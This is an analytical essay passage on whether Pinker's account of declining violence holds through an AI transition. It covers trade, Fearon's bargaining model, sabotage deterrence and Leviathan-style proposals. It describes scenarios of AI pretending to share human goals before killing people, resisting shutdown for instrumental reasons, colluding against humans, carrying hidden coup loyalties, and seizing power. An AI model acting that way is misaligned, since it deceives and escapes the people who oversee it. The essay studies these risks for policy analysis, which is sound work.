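Pinker doubts that AI would attack people mainly because he considers intelligence and goals separate. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from *Enlightenment Now* in Popular Science, he argues that human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is competitive. A system that people design, he adds, need not have those goals and could even be as self-sacrificing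 as the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that cook themselves for humans to eat.

Pinker has kept to this general position. In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a coauthor of the forecast "AI 2027", challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He acknowledged in the subtitle that the dangers of AI are real, but stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous. Two months later, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he attacked the "AI 2027" ending in which a superintelligent AI pretends to share human goals and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

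Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) disputes Pinker's claim that intelligence is a mechanism suited to some problems and not others, rather than a quantity that can keep growing. It argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that Pinker has repeatedly doubted improvements that then happened. In 2022 Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome failures at simple arithmetic, but by 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Pinker's doubts about capability have therefore held up poorly, though his argument about motives doesn't depend on them.

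The usual reply to the argument about motives is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system may seek power as a means to almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease can do more with more computers and nothing if someone switches it off, so it could resist people without any desire to rule them. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker's remarks about an "alpha-male lust for domination" miss this argument. The ending he quotes from "AI 2027", in which the AI kills people because they are in its way, fits their complaint.

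Pinker's own account of violence also supports the reply. Only one of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, reputation, has much to do with dominance. An AI that didn't seek dominance could still fight for gain, or out of fear, as in the Hobbesian trap.

In ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker argues that a system which pursued one goal and ignored all others would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would give it power. This answers the story of an AI that turns people into paperclips because it misunderstands its instructions, but it is a weaker answer to an AI that understands what people want and has learned to pursue different goals. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) considers this second case very likely for AI that far surpasses people.

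Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that instrumental convergence is defined too vaguely to yield real predictions, and that sweeping forecasts made before evidence is available have a poor record. The case for instrumental convergence shows that a capable system could have a reason to seek power. How often real systems would act on that reason depends on what goals training gives them and how strongly they pursue those goals.

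### Does trade still make peace pay?

In Pinker's game, attacking a peaceful neighbor is tempting unless trade adds more than 5 points to the value of mutual peace. Whether trade would deter an AI in the same way depends on how much the AI would lose if it no longer had people to trade with.

An AI that destroyed humanity today would lose nearly everything, because it relies on chips and electricity that people produce. Pinker regards this reliance as insurance against catastrophe, according to a satirical summary by Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. An AI transition would weaken that insurance, because AI would take over making chips and electricity as well as other work.

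Salib and Goldstein give the most developed version of the trade argument in their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They start with humans and capable AIs in a state of nature, meaning without a common authority, where the AIs have goals that people do not share. Each side can leave the other alone or try to disempower it permanently, which for humans could mean shutting the AIs down. As in Pinker's Pacifist's Dilemma, both sides attack although both would prefer peace.

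In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose to change the payoffs of conflict between humans and AIs by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A right not to be harmed would do little, because it gives neither side much to lose by attacking. Enforceable contracts allow many small exchanges, and an attack would end all of them. Suppose a year of trade is worth 2 to each side and a successful attack is worth 10, once. If earlier and later gains count equally, an attacker gains more than it loses only if it expects fewer than five more years of trade.

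Under the theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or check 100 invoices in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or check 5 invoices. If the person spends the hour checking 5 invoices for the AI in exchange for half a report each, the person gets 2.5 reports instead of 1. The AI also gains, because it gives up 2.5 reports but saves the time it needs to write 5. The main objection is that an AI might gain more by taking what people have than by trading with them.

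However, an hour of that person's work is worth at most 5 reports to the AI. If the land and energy that support the person could run a second copy of the AI, that copy would write 100. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better for the AI than no trade, but not that it is better than seizing the land and energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made this objection in a 2024 essay about why superintelligences would not spare Earth a little sunlight.

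Hanson's emphasis on law suggests that AIs that rely on property rights among themselves may avoid robbing humans because it would set a precedent. But they could agree on rules that protect only AIs. The case for trade is strongest while AIs still need people and could not win a conflict without heavy losses, and an AI transition could end both conditions.

### Feminization, sympathy and reason

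Feminization depends on women being less attracted to glory and conquest than men and having influence over decisions. In the Edge essay, Pinker suggested that AI might naturally develop "along female lines", able to solve problems without wanting to dominate. An AI without a taste for glory would lack one motive for war, but gain and fear would remain. Building such an AI also would not preserve women's influence, or anyone else's, over decisions that governments hand to machines.

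Sympathy widens when people who already care about someone learn to care about more people. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they can describe a stranger's point of view very well. But understanding what people feel also helps a system deceive them. Any concern it has for them must come from its training, and the history of human sympathy is little guide to whether training will produce it.

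Sympathy could restrain both sides only if humans also felt it for AIs. Pinker does not seem to want this, since Robbins reports that Pinker calls concern for the suffering of machines "depraved".

Reason is the most promising of these causes because AI may be able to reason very well. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker argues that reasoning leads toward nonviolence if the reasoners care about their own well-being and if they belong to a community whose members can affect one another and exchange arguments. If you can hurt me, I cannot expect you to respect my interests while I ignore yours. An AI that people could neither harm nor help would not meet the second condition.

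Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals also makes it harder to project past declines in violence through an AI transition. If greater intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, it does not bring a wish to be kind either. A better reasoner may see more clearly that war is wasteful, and so look for a less wasteful way to get what it wants.

### Why a fast shift in power can cause war

The causes of past declines in violence could go on restraining people while AI changes the balance of power between their governments. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both could avoid the costs of war by agreeing on a settlement. One of his answers is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later.

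Suppose a state has a 50 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1 if it fights today, but only a 10 percent chance if it fights later, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the state. If it waits, its rival can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a later war, so the rival will concede at most 0.2 to avoid one. The declining state therefore does better by attacking now, even if the rival has no plan to attack.

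Both sides would prefer a deal. The rival also expects only 0.4 from fighting today, so it would be better off leaving the declining state with 0.4 and keeping 0.6. But once the rival is stronger, it can break the deal. To prevent the attack, it must give up something now that it can't take back, or bind itself, for example by letting inspectors limit its growth.

In this model, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the chance falls by 0.4 and the costs are 0.2. If the chance fell only to 40 percent, the rival could concede up to 0.5 later, which would be enough for a peaceful settlement without any payment now.

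The same problem affects contracts between humans and AIs. If people expect to become weaker, they have a reason to shut AIs down while they can, and the AIs have a reason to fear being shut down. The contracts Salib and Goldstein propose would have to bind whichever side later became strong enough to break them.

### Sabotage in an AI race

A war between nuclear powers would cost far more than 0.1, which makes a full preventive attack unattractive, but sabotage would cost less. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states would use sabotage to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI. States could escalate from spying and covert interference to cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centers.

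"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compares it to nuclear deterrence. Each state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage its project. In terms of Fearon's model, the threat of sabotage pushes a rising state to commit to restraint.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, while this scheme relies on a threat to attack before the rival has used force. Pinker also doubts that nuclear weapons explain the Long Peace. He argues that they are so destructive relative to any strategic goal that threatening to use them is practically a bluff, and that countries without them have avoided war too. A threat to damage a data center is easier to believe, but states may also be more willing to carry it out.

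The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in an August 2025 article for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, that such deterrence works only if states can see how close their rivals are to superintelligence, and that much of this progress is hard to observe. A government can count data centers from satellites, but it may miss a better algorithm. It could fail to notice a breakthrough, or attack because of one that never happened. Pinker gives an example of the second mistake in a passage from *Enlightenment Now* that Torres reproduces. The American government justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

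### How AI could make war less likely

Better information could prevent some wars. Fearon also explains that states can fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose two states each believe they have a 70 percent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and each would again lose 0.1 by fighting. Each expects 0.6 from war, and no division of the prize can give both that much. If a forecast that both trusted put the chances at 50 percent, each would expect 0.4, and any division that gave each side between 0.4 and 0.6 would be better for both than fighting. But that trust would be hard to establish, because each state has a reason to exaggerate its strength and to suspect a forecast that favors its rival.

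Verification would help states trust each other's promises. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's project and report whether it had kept to agreed limits, without revealing its secrets. A rising state could then make commitments that others could check. Verification would also ease the Hobbesian trap, since each side would have less reason to suspect a surprise attack.

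Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, though, and inspections cannot cover undeclared projects. Better surveillance could also help a state find its rival's missile launchers and submarines. A state that became confident it could destroy them all at once would have more reason to strike first, and so would a rival that feared losing them.

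## Does the Leviathan argument support trusting centralized power over AI?

Rival states could make safer bargains about AI if a power above them enforced the terms. That is Hobbes's remedy, and several writers on AI have taken it up. But centralized power over AI could mean at least four things:

- A national regulator can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would create one. None is law.
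- One state leads a single project to build the most advanced AI. The economist Samuel Hammond discusses a project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programs in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*.
- A global authority makes rules for every state and can enforce them.
- An AI becomes a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A world government could also be a singleton, but people would run it.

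Each step removes a check on whoever is in charge. A regulator answers to courts and voters, and a company it treats badly can move abroad. A state project would give the strongest AI to the government that courts and voters are supposed to restrain. A global authority would have no rivals, and nobody could leave its territory. An AI singleton might not need people's cooperation. A good argument for letting a regulator block a model therefore does not justify a world government, and justifying a world government would not show that an AI should run it.

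### When punishment is not enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes a case for powers well beyond a regulator's. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be gray because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them from glass, metal and a battery.

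Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

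Pinker's mechanism fails against the few attackers who are willing to die, because no penalty deters them. The police have to stop them before they attack. Suppose one person in a million wants to destroy a city and has the means. That is 8,200 people in a world of 8.2 billion, and police who stopped 99 percent of them would still miss 82.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. But policing would not stop states from attacking one another, and a state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else. Bostrom concludes that general protection requires both extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Better policing alone could make wars worse, since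 the bloodiest wars have relied on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the world should build such a system. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress could end if a bad ideology took over a world government. He argues for preparing early because a new danger might leave only days to respond, while a surveillance system would take years to build.

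Narrower measures may be enough for many technologies. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else needs a DNA synthesis machine. Training the most advanced AI also takes enormous computing power, so a regulator can concentrate on a few companies. The case for watching everyone becomes serious only if ordinary people can build or copy a system capable of mass destruction.

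### Hammond's two dangers

Hammond worries about that kind of spread in the Foundation for American Innovation's essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He imagines cheap glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothing. Society could change its norms, build thicker walls, or create an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect people's glasses. Voluntary restraint would fail, because each person gains from having the glasses even if everyone would prefer a world without them. AI has a similar effect when it identifies people by their walk or works out what they are typing from the sound of the keys.

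Hammond restates Hobbes's case in economic terms. As technology lets individuals do more, they can also do more harm to one another, so the result tends to be either conflict or harsh enforcement. He doesn't conclude that more centralization is better. He fears an AI Leviathan that restores order through mass surveillance, and he also fears the collapse of states that fail to adapt. (His "AI Leviathan" is a global singleton, unlike the coalition that Hendrycks proposes under the same name.)

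If governments change as slowly as usual, Hammond expects them to retreat while private companies take over security, schooling and the settlement of disputes. He would prefer a "constrained" Leviathan, a government that uses AI but stays within limits. He cites economists who found that the US federal bureaucracy grew in the 19th century as railroads and the telegraph made distant officials easier to monitor, which suggests that AI could enlarge the state. But private companies can use AI too, and he expects them to adopt it much faster than governments.

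### A Leviathan made of AIs

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposes a different kind of enforcer, an AI Leviathan. This is a coalition of cooperating AIs, tied to humans, that would restrain AIs that seize power or defect. Hendrycks expects competition to favor AIs that spread by selfish means, and thinks many AIs with different goals could end up in something like Hobbes's state of nature.

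Hendrycks models his coalition of AIs on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which weaker members of a group band together against anyone who tries to rule them. AIs would delegate some of their power to the coalition in return for protection. If one AI tried to seize control, the others would act together to stop it. Developers would have to give AIs with different goals a transparent way to cooperate, and do so early, because security is hard to add later. The internet's designers did not plan for it, and decades of patches have not made up for that. Hendrycks thinks that laws can help prevent a malicious AI from appearing, but that a coalition is the best defense against one that already exists.

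The coalition works only if no member is stronger than all the others combined. Hendrycks warns that power is often highly concentrated, and whether a coalition can work depends on how concentrated it is. If the second strongest of 100 AIs is half as strong as the first, the third a third as strong, and so on, the strongest has 19 percent of the total power, and the rest can restrain it. If the second is instead a quarter as strong, the third a ninth, and so on, the strongest has 61 percent, and no coalition can stop it. Among humans, weapons allow the weak to defeat the strong, but Hendrycks notes that there may be no equivalent against an AI with few vulnerabilities.

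The members could also collude against humans through the same channels they use to coordinate against a defector. Hendrycks wants the coalition and people to depend on each other, as corals and the algae inside them do. He admits that people would have little to offer advanced AIs and that competition would favor AIs that escaped the arrangement. But he argues that a group of AIs with different goals would plausibly be less dangerous than one powerful AI. That depends on their goals really differing, and copies of a single model might all fail in the same way. The coalition also isn't neutral like the bystander in Pinker's account, because its members have a stake in who wins.

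None of these proposals relies much on Pinker. Hendrycks cites *The Better Angels of Our Nature* among general works on cooperation, but bases the AI Leviathan on Hobbes and Boehm. Hammond discusses Hobbes without mentioning Pinker, and Bostrom cites neither. They use Hobbes's reasoning without the historical evidence Pinker collected for it, which is also relevant to what sovereigns do to their subjects.

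### Polecats and lions

John Locke made the classic objection in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wrote that people who accept an absolute ruler to be safe from one another take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Readers often take this as a reply to Hobbes, though Locke does not name him there. Locke also argued that it is worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men.

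In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, roughly four times as many as died in battle. Historians dispute the total. Rummel worked from published estimates of uneven quality, and research in Soviet archives has generally produced far lower figures than the 62 million deaths he attributed to the Soviet Union. The historian Tomislav Dulić judged his figures for Yugoslavia much too high. The total also depends on which famines count as murder. Rummel later added about 38 million deaths from the famine under Mao, after deciding that it had been intentional. But even half of his original total would be about twice the number of battle deaths.

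Even by Rummel's estimate, life under a state looks safer on average than life without one. His estimate comes to about 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year over the whole period, compared with 524 from war in Pinker's sample of non-state societies, which may be unrepresentative. The worst states were far more dangerous than either average. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's population in under four years, or more than 5,000 per 100,000 a year. Someone assigned to a state at random might still reasonably prefer the risk to having no state. A single world authority would put everyone under the same ruler, so the low average across many states would not protect anyone if that ruler were bad.

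Pinker concedes much of this, and cites Rummel's data to show that democracies are "vastly less murderous" than other governments. Rummel attributed about 2 million of the 169 million deaths to democracies and 138 million to totalitarian states, a gap that would remain even if the totals contained large errors. Pinker also suggests that the 20th century was unlucky, because three men, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, took over powerful states and were responsible for most of the century's deaths from war and genocide. If so, it matters a great deal who controls a powerful state, and it would matter even more if power were centralized further. Pinker's evidence supports states that can keep order but whose citizens can restrain them.

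### What stops the sovereign from taking more?

In the penalty game, the sovereign only punishes attackers. If it also takes an amount *t* from every subject, whatever they do, mutual peace is worth 5 − *t*. Subjects have the same reasons as before to keep the peace with one another, because *t* reduces every payoff equally. As long as *t* is below 55, they are also better off than in mutual war without a sovereign, which is worth −50. This fits Hobbes's argument that almost any ruler is better than none. But nothing in the game limits *t*. If the sovereign takes 80, peace is worth −75, which is worse than war without a sovereign, and the subjects can do nothing about it.

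Suppose they can revolt together, which loses each of them *c* and has a probability *r* of reducing *t* to zero. Revolting leaves each with an expected 5 − *c* − (1 − *r*)*t*, so they do better by revolting when *t* is greater than *c*/*r*. If *c* is 10 and *r* is 50 percent, the sovereign can take up to 20 without provoking a revolt. If AI surveillance and police cut *r* to 5 percent, the sovereign can take up to 200.

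Real rulers have faced other limits too, and AI could weaken most of them:

| Limit | Why it restrains a ruler | What could remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taxpayers | The ruler needs the wealth they produce | AI and robots produce the wealth |
| Soldiers and officials | They can refuse orders | AI systems carry out the orders |
| Elections | Voters can dismiss the government | The ruler ignores the result and has loyal AI forces |
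| Courts | Officials obey judges | AI officials obey only the ruler |
| Emigration | Workers and businesses can leave | The ruler no longer needs them, or there is nowhere else to go |
| Rival states | They can outcompete or defeat a bad government | One state gains a decisive lead, or a world government replaces them all |

Pinker compares a selfish ruler to a farmer. Such a ruler stops his subjects from killing one another because he needs them. If machines did all the work, he would lose little when subjects died.

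Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about economic and political elites. They have always depended on other people's labor, which gave them a reason to accept reforms such as public education. With capable AI and humanoid robots, they would have a reason to undo those reforms and no reason to support a basic income for people who lost their jobs. Carvalho treats the worst version of this as a tail risk.

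Bostrom replies in part in a footnote. He says an AI police force would let a ruler stay in power without mass killing, and an automated economy could be rich enough to give everyone a high standard of living with a small share of its income. That weakens the motive for murder, but people would still depend on the ruler's generosity.

### Losing the limits suddenly or slowly

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group seize power. Coups have always needed the help of many people, any of whom might refuse, but AI could remove that need in three ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone involved in training an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which would spread to every institution that used the AI. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to AI that was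 far better than its opponents at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Armies would first have to hand AI systems real control over weapons, which would give others time to object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several institutions. An AI soldier that reliably refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than a human one. However, these protections would need approval from the leaders they are meant to restrain. Centralization makes the problem harder because a single state project would give a conspirator one system to corrupt, while a secret loyalty in one company's model might not reach an army that buys from several companies.

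*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could slowly lose influence over institutions without a coup or an AI that seeks power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each decision to replace people with AI may make sense on its own, especially when competitors are doing the same. But as these decisions add up, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and people have fewer ways to make them.

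People would still have votes and property, and could use AI to defend their interests. Dependence on taxpayers is also only one of the things that keep a government accountable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from oil and gas, though many other oil-rich states are autocracies. Good institutions can therefore survive when a government gains a source of income that needs few workers. But Norway still relies on people to staff its army, courts and ministries, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

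### Between a weak state and a despotic one

A weak state would not solve these problems, because it could not stop people from using AI to harm one another. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty requires a strong state and a society strong enough to control it, and that each must keep growing to match the other. In the extended game, this would require a state that can impose the penalty and subjects who can keep *t* low.

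In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson call a state that society controls a Shackled Leviathan. A Despotic Leviathan overpowers society, an Absent Leviathan cannot keep order, and a Paper Leviathan looks like a state but has little capacity to govern. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the United States and the United Kingdom as examples of shackled states, China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as despotic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo as absent, and Colombia as paper. It uses language models to score the power of state and society and largely reproduces the book's categories, although it places late 20th-century Colombia closer to the corridor, where the two are balanced. The models may have learned about the book in training, so their agreement with it is weak evidence for the theory.

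*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. AGI could lead to despotism by making surveillance and control much more effective, or it could leave governments unable to govern if it spread quickly to private groups. The paper recommends technical safeguards, human oversight within institutions that use AI, and regulation that adapts as the technology changes.

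In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Future Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock compares governing AGI to walking a highwire in gusts of wind. The comparison is apt, but it makes state abuse and state weakness look like opposites, and a government could have both problems at once. It could spy effectively on its critics and still fail to stop a private group from building a weapon. Making the state stronger in general would not fix that, so the important question is which powers it needs and who can check them.

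The Leviathan argument best supports a national regulator, which gives the state one more power but leaves elections, courts, emigration and rival states in place. A state-led project is harder to justify because it could give the state an army that cannot refuse orders, which no state has ever had. The argument supports a global authority even less, because Pinker's evidence comes from rival states and includes no world government. Those states could lose wars, trade and people to their neighbors, and we don't know how they would have treated their subjects without that pressure. Support is weakest for an AI singleton, which has no precedent.

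Some future technology may still make a global authority necessary. Even then, Bostrom's argument only supports giving it the power to prevent civilization-scale disasters, such as war between great powers or a race to build weapons of mass destruction.
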